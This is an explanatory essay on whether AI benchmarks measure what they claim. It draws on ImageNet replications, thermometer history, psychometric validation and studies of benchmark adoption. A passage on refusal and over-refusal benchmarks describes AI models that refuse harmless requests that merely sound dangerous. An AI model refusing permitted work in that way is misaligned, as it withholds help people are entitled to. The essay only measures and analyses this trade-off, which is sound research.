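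In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set, now known as ImageNetV2, by repeating the process behind the original ImageNet. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period, using the original kinds of search. They then showed grids of 48 pictures to paid online workers and asked them, in instructions close to the original ones, to select the pictures that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture. For each of the 1,000 categories, the researchers drew ten pictures that workers had selected about as often as pictures from the old test set, without using the classifiers' results.

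Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers' ranking barely changed. The first-place classifier dropped to third and the fourth-place one rose to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new pictures. ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place and AlexNet in 64th.

The researchers also drew two easier test sets from the same candidates. Average accuracy on the set of pictures that workers selected most often was about 14 points higher than on ImageNetV2. For all three test sets, the new scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones. Seemingly small decisions about which pictures to include changed the scores more than the ranking.

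A simple model from the same paper shows how a single ability could produce this pattern. Give each classifier a skill s and each picture a difficulty t, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, a classifier's accuracy is

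Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1))

Accuracy rises with s for any m and v, so harder pictures can lower every score but can't change the order. A harder test might take one classifier from 80% to 71% and another from 75% to 65%. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The order could change if classifiers differed in more than one skill.

ImageNetV2 is very close to the original ImageNet, with the same categories and the same image source, and the researchers tested classifiers trained on ImageNet. The result shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular set of pictures, but it provides little evidence about whether a different kind of test would give the same order.

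### A deliberately different dataset

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot* from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. It has 1,000 pictures for each of 1,000 categories, none of which appear in ImageNet. A language model not trained on ImageNet matched captions to dictionary definitions of the categories, and nobody checked the labels by hand, so they are noisy. The best classifier reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet.

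The nine designs trained on ImageNot ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, which would happen by chance once in 362,880 attempts. Their gains over AlexNet, the oldest of the nine, were also similar, and the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

Salaudeen and Hardt gave every design the same limited number of tuning runs and fixed the range of settings in advance, to avoid tuning the designs towards the order they expected. They would widen the range only if a design failed to train at all, and then for all nine. This doesn't remove every choice, but it prevents the most obvious way of selecting for agreement.

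*ImageNot* is good evidence that a ranking can hold on a drastically different test without anyone selecting for agreement. But the nine designs had already been through an earlier selection. Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that had been influential, judging this partly by how many popular software libraries included them. A design that worked on ImageNet but failed elsewhere would have been less likely to spread.

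Designs without such a history can behave differently. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) reports results for 500 randomly generated classifier designs, each trained from scratch on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects, but the relationship reversed on a dataset of power lines. A common ranking therefore has to be tested for, even when all the tasks are image classification.

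The order of the best classifiers is also less certain than the overall order. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabeled ImageNet's test pictures more carefully. Scores under the old and new labels had a strong linear relationship among the less accurate half of the classifiers, but a weaker one among the more accurate half. Judged by the new labels, some of the best classifiers were already more accurate than the old labels.

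No experiment on language models is as clean as *ImageNot*, because training dozens of large models from scratch on a new dataset would cost too much. The closest equivalent is probably Zhang and colleagues' comparison with freshly collected text. Together with the image results, it makes shared ability the more likely main reason benchmarks agree on the rough order of models. It doesn't rule out that selection strengthens the agreement, and it offers little evidence about the order among the leading models.

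### What the first factor leaves over

If an agreement filter has had much effect on language benchmarks, the effect should show up in the variation that the first component doesn't explain. A filter would tend to remove tests of unusual skills, so the remaining benchmarks would make the models' abilities look more one-dimensional than they are.

In 2025, Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to scores on the benchmarks used in its capability index, including only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for only about half the variation, less than Krakauer or Zhang and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the tests were more varied. Epoch AI then compared the other components with components from random data of the same shape. The second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise.

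The second component is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that Epoch AI calls "Claudiness". It has high weights on agentic benchmarks such as OSWorld and negative weights on video and hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o.

These details are uncertain because Epoch AI estimated many missing benchmark scores from those of the five most similar models, which could make existing patterns look stronger. But the second component fits Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding, and Epoch AI considers it likely that the company shaped its models this way on purpose.

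Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them. The difference matters when forecasting capabilities from a single factor, because progress on one task would bring progress on others only in the deep world. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's models became excellent at agentic coding without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

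In the train-before-test results, equal preparation cut the second component's share of the variation from 13% to 7% across all 61 models, and from 9% to 2% among the Qwen models. Much of what looked like specialised ability in those models was probably a difference in preparation. The same may be true of Claudiness, but checking would require giving Claude and GPT models identical fine-tuning on each benchmark.

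As another check, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark of something unusual that models have not trained for and seeing whether its scores follow the first component. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model.

The second component gives some evidence about how strict any filter has been. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.6 with general ability and 0.6 with a separate agentic skill would fail the 0.7 cut-off in the earlier example, so a set of benchmarks chosen that way would barely reflect the agentic skill. Yet Epoch AI's data include several agentic benchmarks that depart from the general pattern in the same direction. Epoch AI suspects a different kind of selection, in which benchmarks attract attention because the top models score poorly on them. Selecting for difficulty could let in tests that a filter for agreement would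 exclude.

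## Is checking a new test against old rankings sound practice?

Scientists in other fields routinely compare a new test with what they already know, and the simplest form of this check is hard to fault. If a new reading test gives six-year-olds and ten-year-olds the same average score, the test is probably wrong, because other evidence shows that ten-year-olds read better. Psychologists call this check known-groups validation. A test is suspect if it can't separate groups known to differ in what it measures. An AI equivalent is to check that a new reasoning benchmark puts a current frontier model above GPT-2.

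How much a benchmark's maker can learn from the check depends on how certain the expected order is. Suppose that 80% of draft benchmarks are sound and the rest are broken. A sound benchmark ranks a frontier model above a small, old one 99% of the time, and a broken one does so 60% of the time. For two closely matched leading models, a sound benchmark produces the accepted order 70% of the time and a broken one 50%. With these invented figures, the maker can use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that a benchmark is sound, given the result.

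| Models compared | Chance the benchmark is sound if the order is as expected | Chance it is sound if the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model and small, old model | 87% | 9% |
| Two closely matched leaders | 85% | 71% |

If a benchmark produces the expected order, the chance that it is sound barely rises above 80% in either comparison. A benchmark that puts the small, old model first is almost certainly broken, but one that only swaps the two leaders is still probably sound.

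For some qualities, no groups of models are already known to differ. Few people doubt that frontier models reason better than GPT-2, but it is much less obvious which models should score as less biased.

### How new thermometers replaced older standards

Checking a test against groups already known to differ answers only rough questions. A finer instrument is useful partly because its readings sometimes contradict the older one's, and the history of the thermometer shows how people can come to trust the new readings when that happens. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture slides on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, traces that history from the sense of touch onwards.

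The next standard after touch was the thermoscope, which has a fluid that expands as it warms but no numbered scale. People had reason to trust it only because it mostly agreed with touch, rising when things felt hotter. But if you move one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl, the bowl feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows that the water is equally warm throughout. It makes sense to believe the thermoscope here, even though people first trusted it because it agreed with touch. The NYU slides list this as a case of self-correction. Under Chang's "principle of respect", a new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but the old one is not the final authority.

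When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol one read 44°C and a water one 26°C, and nobody could look up the true temperature to see which was right. In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault used a test that didn't require knowing it but that an instrument could still fail. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, according to the NYU slides.

Mercury thermometers failed because they disagreed with each other at high temperatures. They all read 100°C at the boiling point of water, but when an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in ordinary glass read 354.0°C and mercury in crystal glass read 360.5°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault therefore chose air for temperatures above 100°C, although mercury had been a respected choice since the 1770s. The mercury readings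 also show that instruments can agree in the range where they were calibrated and still disagree outside it.

The measurement of furnace heat is a less reassuring precedent. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed a scale based on how much pieces of clay shrink when fired. Others used the expansion of platinum, the amount of ice a hot object melted, or the time the object took to cool. According to the NYU slides, Chang thinks these rival methods were no better established than Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Wedgwood's scale lost to them, and it looks very much as if it was rejected because it disagreed with them.

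Checking methods of measuring high temperatures against each other seems to have worked. Wedgwood's scale put the melting point of gold at 5,237°F, while other methods gave figures between about 1,300°F and 2,600°F. The modern figure is about 1,950°F. The other methods relied on different physical effects, so they had no obvious reason to err in the same direction. AI benchmarks are less independent, since many share a question format and the models are trained on much of the same text.

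The circularity of checking instruments against other instruments therefore doesn't make the practice unsound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes how each round of standard-setting can respect the existing standards while correcting them. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that this process applies to all measurement, including tests of people's sense of smell. But unlike a new thermometer, which doesn't change the temperature at which water boils, a popular AI benchmark can change the performance it measures, because developers train their models for it.

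### How intelligence tests were built to agree

Early intelligence testing began by checking tasks against known groups, which was reasonable. *The Measurement of Intelligence* (Terman, 1916) describes how the French psychologist Alfred Binet tried out tasks on children of different ages. He dropped a task if older children passed it hardly more often than younger ones. A task also had to separate children already considered bright from children of the same age considered dull. Brightness was a much less reliable standard than age, because it was what the tasks were supposed to measure.

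For the Stanford revision of Binet's scale, Terman tested about 1,000 children and used the scale as the standard for judging each task. He split the children of each age into three groups by IQ (below 90, 90 to 109, and 110 or above) and checked how often each group passed each task. He considered a task satisfactory only if the top group passed it decidedly more often than the bottom group. Once a task met that condition, he wrote, it "stands or falls with the scale as a whole."

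This was a real test, and its results contradicted some expert opinion. Certain tasks that critics had attacked did well, while others with an excellent reputation were dropped. But whenever a task's results conflicted with the scale, the scale was assumed to be right, so the test would never have revealed an error shared by most of the tasks.

Such a rule can remove a minority skill from a test. Suppose a test has 40 questions on one ability and 10 on another, unrelated one, and each question correlates 0.5 with the ability it measures. The 40 questions will each correlate about 0.50 with the total score. The other 10 will each correlate only about 0.15 with it, although they measure their own ability just as well. A rule that drops every question whose correlation with the total is below 0.3 would remove all 10, and the test would look more consistent afterwards.

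Terman did compare his scale with some outside evidence. Thirty businessmen, nearly all with little schooling, scored as well as pupils in the last two years of high school, so the scale apparently wasn't just measuring education. But he also used those businessmen to set the scale's adult levels, so this was a weaker check than testing new people would have been.

Building a test to give a certain result also changes what that result means. Binet's scale had made the average five-year-old look almost a year ahead and the average twelve-year-old about a year behind. Over three rounds of revision, Terman moved tasks between age levels and changed the scoring until the median IQ at each age was close to 100. That is a sensible way to define a scale, but nobody could then cite the median of 100 as a discovery about children, because the test was designed to produce it.

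The same logic applies to differences between the sexes. The makers of one test for children rejected a cube-counting task partly because boys did much better on it than girls. There can be good reasons for this, but if test makers remove enough tasks like this, equal average scores for boys and girls will reflect which tasks they kept.

### When agreement counts against a test

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets a stricter standard than agreement alone. It proposes measuring several qualities by several methods and comparing all the correlations. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with tests of the same quality that use a different method, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of other qualities.

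They gave four requirements. The first, for convergent validity, is that two different methods of measuring the same quality should have a correlation clearly above zero and large enough to take seriously. The other three are for discriminant validity. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between tests of different qualities that use different methods, and higher than those between tests of different qualities that use the same method. The qualities should also be related to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

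The comparison with tests that share a method is often the hardest to pass. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and also took a word-association test of the same four traits. The two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, apparently because all the ratings came from classmates.

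Campbell and Fiske also point out that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with another test. Their classic example is a test of "social intelligence", which the psychologist R. L. Thorndike compared with a test of general mental alertness in 1936. Each test had a memory task, a comprehension task and a vocabulary task. The averages below come from the individual correlations they list.

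| Pairs of tasks | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Both social intelligence, different kinds of task | 0.28 |
| Both mental alertness, different kinds of task | 0.48 |
| One of each, same kind of task | 0.42 |
| One of each, different kinds of task | 0.33 |

The social intelligence tasks correlated less with each other than with the mental alertness tasks, so the full comparison provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. But all the correlations were positive, so someone who checked only for agreement with an established test would have found the results encouraging.

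AI researchers who practise benchmark agreement testing usually check little more than the first requirement. If a new planning benchmark had a rho of 0.95 with a general knowledge exam, its makers might present this as validation, but Campbell and Fiske would have asked whether the benchmark measured planning at all. They also treated agreement between nearly identical methods as evidence of reliability (that a measurement is repeatable), not of validity. Two multiple-choice exams that rank models alike are closer to a repeated measurement than to independent confirmation.

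*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* still calls the 65-year-old framework foundational, although it proposes replacing correlations between raw scores with correlations between statistically estimated traits. Some philosophers think a pattern of correlations is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the quality it measures exists and differences in that quality cause differences in the scores. Anna Alexandrova accepts this kind of validation in principle, but objects that researchers on well-being often skip the theory of what they are measuring, which reduces validation to a technical exercise.

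### Applying the check to 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach for AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 testing capabilities and 39 testing safety. The models whose sizes are public range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. The researchers labeled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They then checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels.

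They also checked individual questions, using a formula that gives the chance of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is an AI model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single θ per AI model and once with a separate θ for each AI model on each benchmark. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions for answers left out of the fitting. They measured the improvement by the change in AUC, the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

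Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed consistently, but those with different labels often agreed just as well. Summarisation was the exception. Modelling separate abilities improved AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks and 0.011 for mixed pairs. Pairs of reasoning benchmarks were therefore slightly harder to treat as one test than mixed pairs. Desai and colleagues conclude that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks don't measure distinguishable concepts.

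That may be too strong, because a dominant general ability can hide smaller differences. Suppose two reasoning benchmarks correlate at 0.80, a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark correlate at 0.75, and every benchmark correlates at 0.85 with general ability. The correlation that remains after removing general ability is (r − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²), which is 0.28 for the two reasoning benchmarks and 0.10 for the mixed pair. Desai and colleagues suggested a similar adjustment for future work but did not make it. Their results show only that the usual rankings, across models of very different sizes, can't be used to distinguish the two concepts.

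Safety benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias often correlated only weakly with others under the same label, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. Using separate abilities improved AUC by an average of 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label, compared with 0.012 for capability benchmarks. Benchmarks under some safety labels correlated more with capability benchmarks than with each other. The researchers don't take weak correlation as proof that the benchmarks are badly made, since a label such as bias may cover several unrelated things. Still, a buyer or regulator who sees a good result on one bias benchmark learns little about how the model would do on another.

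### Format, bias and refusal

The method of testing had a strong effect, as it did in the schoolchildren's ratings. Results on one bias benchmark's gender questions agreed more with results on its race questions than with results on gender questions in other benchmarks. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and estimated how much a shared scoring format and a shared concept each contributed to agreement. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether an AI judge did the scoring, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and about zero for concept.

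The data behind the second result can barely separate format from concept, because every benchmark with an AI judge in that comparison was a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark used another format. That one was multiple-choice, and its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the other refusal benchmarks, which supports the researchers' reading.

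BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may partly measure reasoning ability. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.15 in absolute value (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet Desai and colleagues found that this score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

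The researchers had a reason to test BBQ because an earlier study had linked it to reasoning. They reported a similar gap of 0.14 for DecodingTrust-Fair, a fairness test that seemed closer to knowledge than to bias. But they chose that hypothesis after seeing in the same data that the test correlated strongly with knowledge benchmarks, so the p-value of 0.002 overstates the evidence for the gap, though the gap may be real.

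Over-refusal benchmarks were meant to rank models differently from existing tests. A refusal benchmark rewards a model for declining harmful requests, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. The same model would completely fail an over-refusal benchmark, which uses harmless requests that may sound dangerous. Models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal, so a requirement to match the refusal rankings would have ruled these benchmarks out.

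Using separate abilities instead of a shared one improved AUC by 0.062 for pairs with one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark, more than for any other combination of labels. Both kinds of benchmark may still measure a single tendency to refuse, which helps on one and hurts on the other. That would also produce a large improvement, because the formula with a shared ability can't represent opposite effects. Either way, reporting both scores reveals a trade-off that refusal scores alone would hide.

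### When agreement is good evidence

Desai and colleagues' own agreement filter is a good example of the practice. They compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier large-scale study, on 14 shared benchmarks and three shared models, and excluded the four benchmarks on which the models ranked differently in the two studies. The check was narrow, since three models have only six possible orders, and HELM had tested the base versions of the Llama models while they tested the chat versions. But it compared two runs of the same benchmark, which should agree far more closely than two different benchmarks.

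The researchers then read the models' answers to find out what went wrong. On one excluded benchmark, Llama 2 70B gave no answer that the scoring program could read. The instructions for another, bAbI, required a one-word reply, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong. These are faults in the test or its scoring, whichever model comes first. The researchers also published the correlations for all 56 benchmarks, including four they dropped for format problems and four they dropped for saturation, so readers can see what the exclusions changed.

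A new benchmark's agreement with old rankings is evidence that it is sound when it could have disagreed and its makers would have reported the disagreement. Suppose a team announces that its benchmark has a rho of 0.8 with the consensus ranking. If a sound benchmark had an 80% chance of producing that result and a broken one had a 20% chance, the announcement multiplies the odds that the benchmark is sound by four. But if the team would have kept revising the benchmark until rho reached 0.8, both chances are close to 100%, and the announcement is almost no evidence of soundness.

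The new ranking also needs a realistic chance of differing from the old one. That chance is small when the test only has to rank a frontier model above GPT-2, or when both tests are multiple-choice exams. A stronger check would compare models of similar strength, using a different format and enough questions to tell the models apart. The benchmark's makers would say in advance which existing benchmarks it should resemble and which it should differ from, then read a sample of answers whether or not the ranking surprised them. This needn't be expensive, because Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers and scores. A team could run a new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the results with those from dozens of existing benchmarks.

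## Which benchmarks do AI developers adopt, and what predicts it?

AI developers have a few benchmarks in common and many that hardly anyone else uses. Of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues collected from 2025 model announcements, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single model release.

To rank the benchmarks by popularity, the researchers multiplied the number of developers that mentioned each one by the number of releases that mentioned it, then took the square root. A benchmark that one developer mentions in 16 releases scores 4, the same as one that four developers mention in one release each. This keeps a developer with many releases from dominating the list.

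The table lists the nine most popular benchmarks and their ranks among different groups. AIME is a US high-school mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, MMMU has college-level questions with images, and SimpleQA has short factual questions.

| Benchmark | Overall | Chinese developers | Western developers | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
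| AIME 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| MMMU | 6 | 30 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| SimpleQA | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

Many announcements omit even these popular benchmarks. AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most mentioned benchmark in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

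The 63.2% figure somewhat overstates how divided developers are. About 28% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so other developers had only months or weeks to adopt them. Some also test images, audio or video, which not every model handles. And Baack and colleagues left out model cards and technical reports, where developers report many more results.

These counts don't show whether developers prefer benchmarks that confirm the consensus ranking. Most benchmarks would have few users if developers adopted only those that agreed with the consensus, but the same could happen if developers just had different preferences. The dataset records which benchmarks developers mention but not how those benchmarks rank models, so it can't show whether the 85 shared benchmarks agree with the consensus more than the other 146 do.

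### Developers increasingly make their own tests

Of the people who wrote benchmarks published in 2025, 49.3% worked in industry and 33.0% in academia. The industry share was 64.5% for the benchmarks that Western developers used. Developers made or helped make 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and more than half of those 36 came out in 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks.

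A developer can also influence a benchmark by paying for it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. OpenAI and the benchmark's maker had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

A developer that makes a benchmark usually sees its own models' results before anyone else does, so it could change or drop the benchmark if those results are disappointing. Favouring its own models in this way would help confirm the consensus ranking only if those models were already at the top.

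### Errors did not stop Humanity's Last Exam

The history of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is evidence that developers don't simply adopt the best-made benchmarks. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced HLE in January 2025, in the paper *Humanity's Last Exam*, as a set of expert-level questions meant to be the last broad academic test of its kind. The version they finalised later that year has 2,500 questions. In July, FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of them (± 3.7 percentage points).

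According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts who vetted the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind HLE, later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%. Yet more than 60% of HLE's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after the FutureHouse review.

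About half of the time between HLE's launch and the end of the year also came after the review, and mentions of a successful new benchmark would normally grow over time. The review didn't stop developers from adopting HLE, but it may have slowed them down.

Developers could also have had a defensible reason to keep using HLE. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of its questions, so if 29% of those answers were wrong and the rest of the test was sound, the errors would affect about 5% of the questions. Wrong answers in the key lower every model's score, but they change the ranking only if some models match them more often than others.

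Flaws are common in other benchmarks too. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including those that five leading developers used in recent releases. The agent reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. Some of these were probably false alarms. On three benchmarks that people had already checked, only 41% to 58% of the agent's findings closely matched known faults, although the lists of known faults were incomplete.

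The share of tasks with major problems was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), the subjects of many of the most popular benchmarks. Developers may be choosing these benchmarks for their quality or for their convenience. A program can check a number or run a piece of code, which makes the tests easier both to use and to get right.

### Famous authors and code that runs

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the only study here that directly examines what predicts adoption. It covers 31 safety benchmarks, which test for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) and hallucination. It measures adoption by citations per day since publication, excluding self-citations.

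The best predictor was the prominence of a benchmark's most prominent author, which Chu and colleagues measured by h-index, the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. The correlation (rho) between this h-index and the benchmark's citations per day was 0.71. Famous names could attract attention, or prominent researchers could make better benchmarks, and Chu and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

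Two researchers also spent up to four hours trying to run each benchmark's code. Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes. These were cited significantly more often than benchmarks with no accessible code, while benchmarks whose code needed repairs were not. Citations had no significant relationship with how well the code was written, whether industry was involved, or whether the paper had been formally published.

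With only 31 benchmarks, these null results are weak evidence that no correlation exists. A true correlation of 0.3 would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time, and less often after correcting for multiple tests, as the researchers rightly did.

Citations also show what researchers notice, which may differ from what developers report. None of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements tested safety or bias, so the results on safety tests may not apply to the tests developers use to promote their models. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether a benchmark agreed with existing rankings, so authors' prominence could also be a proxy for such agreement.

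### Age and difficulty

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected 416 benchmarks from developers' technical reports on 117 models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They kept 158, all with scores for at least three models, and compared how many models had reported scores on each benchmark with the benchmark's other properties.

The number of models reported on a benchmark correlated only weakly with how well the benchmark separated the models (rho = 0.24), and hardly at all with headroom, which is how far the models still were from a perfect score (rho = -0.03). Age also made almost no difference overall (rho = 0.02), but among benchmarks less than six months old, the older ones tended to have more models reported on them (rho = 0.62). New benchmarks therefore seem to gain users for some months, after which age is a poor predictor of adoption.

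Leaving out rarely used benchmarks probably weakened these correlations by narrowing the range of adoption. Another problem is that the headroom figure describes benchmarks at the end of the period, not when developers chose them. AIME 2025 had results for 61 models and very little headroom left, but developers may well have adopted it because it was hard at the time.

The record of which models are reported on which tests gives clearer evidence that difficulty matters. Zhu and colleagues gave each model a capability score, based mainly on how often it beat other models on the remaining benchmarks. To measure a benchmark's adoption, they added up the scores of the models reported on it, divided by the total for all models, and took the square root. Squaring their published figures gives the share of models weighted by capability, which can be compared with the unweighted share.

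| Benchmark | Models reported | Share of the 117 models | Share weighted by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61 | 52% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | 48% | 59% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47 | 40% | 33% |
| BrowseComp | 36 | 31% | 42% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 9% | 4% |

Developers of stronger models are more likely to report HLE and BrowseComp, which are both hard, while reports on weaker models more often include MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. The capability score gives some credit for having results on many benchmarks, so part of the difference may come from developers that report more. Still, we would expect this pattern if developers chose tests on which their models score well above zero and well below the maximum.

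This could make a benchmark agree with the existing ranking by accident. If only strong models appear on a hard benchmark, the results will seem to confirm that those models belong at the top, even though no one has compared them with weaker ones.

### Other reasons to adopt a benchmark

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* that a popular benchmark is hard to abandon because people want to compare new models with earlier ones. Google told the outlet that it reports academic benchmarks partly so that researchers can put its progress in context. This desire for comparison would explain why MMLU, which dates from 2020, was still the tenth most popular benchmark in 2025, but not why so many benchmarks have only one user.

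The cost of running a benchmark probably matters most to developers with little money. Large companies seem willing to pay a lot for a prominent result. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

Fashion also affects which benchmarks developers adopt. All 12 of the strategic planning benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data came out in 2025, as did seven of the 13 that test the use of software tools. During the year, developers mentioned such agentic tests more often and mathematics and coding tests less often. They also relabelled existing tests. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, agents or "cost-efficient intelligence".

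A developer can have any of these motives without caring how a benchmark ranks the models. But developers who copy earlier users' choice of benchmarks to make results comparable will also copy any preference those users had for benchmarks that agree with the existing ranking.

### When every developer wants to come first

Developers also have reason to care about rankings, since they want their own models to look good. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how they can publish results only from the benchmarks on which their models do well. This is selection by result, but each developer would be selecting for a different result.

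Suppose four developers have equally good models, and many tests each rank the models at random. Each developer highlights only the tests on which its own model comes first. Four models make six pairs. Two tests highlighted by the same developer always agree on the three pairs that include its model and agree on each of the other three half the time, on average, so the expected tau between the tests is 3/6, or 0.5. Two tests highlighted by different developers always disagree about which of the two developers' models is better and agree on each of the other five pairs half the time, on average, so the expected tau is -1/6, or about -0.17.

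If the four developers highlight equally many tests, the average tau across all pairs of tests is still 0, so self-promotion by all four would not create a common ranking. But the rankings on the tests one developer highlights would be more similar to each other than to the rankings on the tests its rivals highlight. This could also happen because a developer's tests measure the same skill, so anyone looking for self-promotion would have to compare tests of the same skill.

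A company whose model is already accepted as the leader can promote itself by reporting benchmarks that confirm the existing ranking. If other developers copy its choice of benchmarks, perhaps because customers expect the comparison, those benchmarks could spread. Developers further down the ranking would gain most from a benchmark that contradicts it.

There is limited direct evidence for the suspicion that developers report benchmark results selectively. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had reported results with ten on which none had. If developers trained for the reported tests or chose them because the results were flattering, their models should have looked more capable on those nine than on the other ten. The difference was not statistically significant.

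Nineteen benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect. The comparison also treats a benchmark that one company reports as if every company had chosen it. If Anthropic picked tests that favoured Claude and OpenAI picked tests that favoured GPT models, the two preferences could cancel out.

### The study that is missing

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether a benchmark's early agreement with the consensus ranking predicts its later adoption, though most of the data needed to test this already exist.

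The sample would have to include benchmarks that developers ignored, so researchers couldn't build it from model announcements. They could start with the benchmark papers accepted at a large conference, as Wang and colleagues did for part of their sample, using the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Peer reviewers may also favour familiar rankings, so adding benchmarks that appeared only as preprints would help.

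The outcome would be whether, within 12 months of a benchmark's release, each developer other than its maker mentioned it in a model announcement. A fixed period matters because new benchmarks take months to gain users. Baack and colleagues have released their data for 2025, but following the newer benchmarks for a full year would require extending the data through 2026. Zhu and colleagues' collection of technical reports could be a second measure of adoption.

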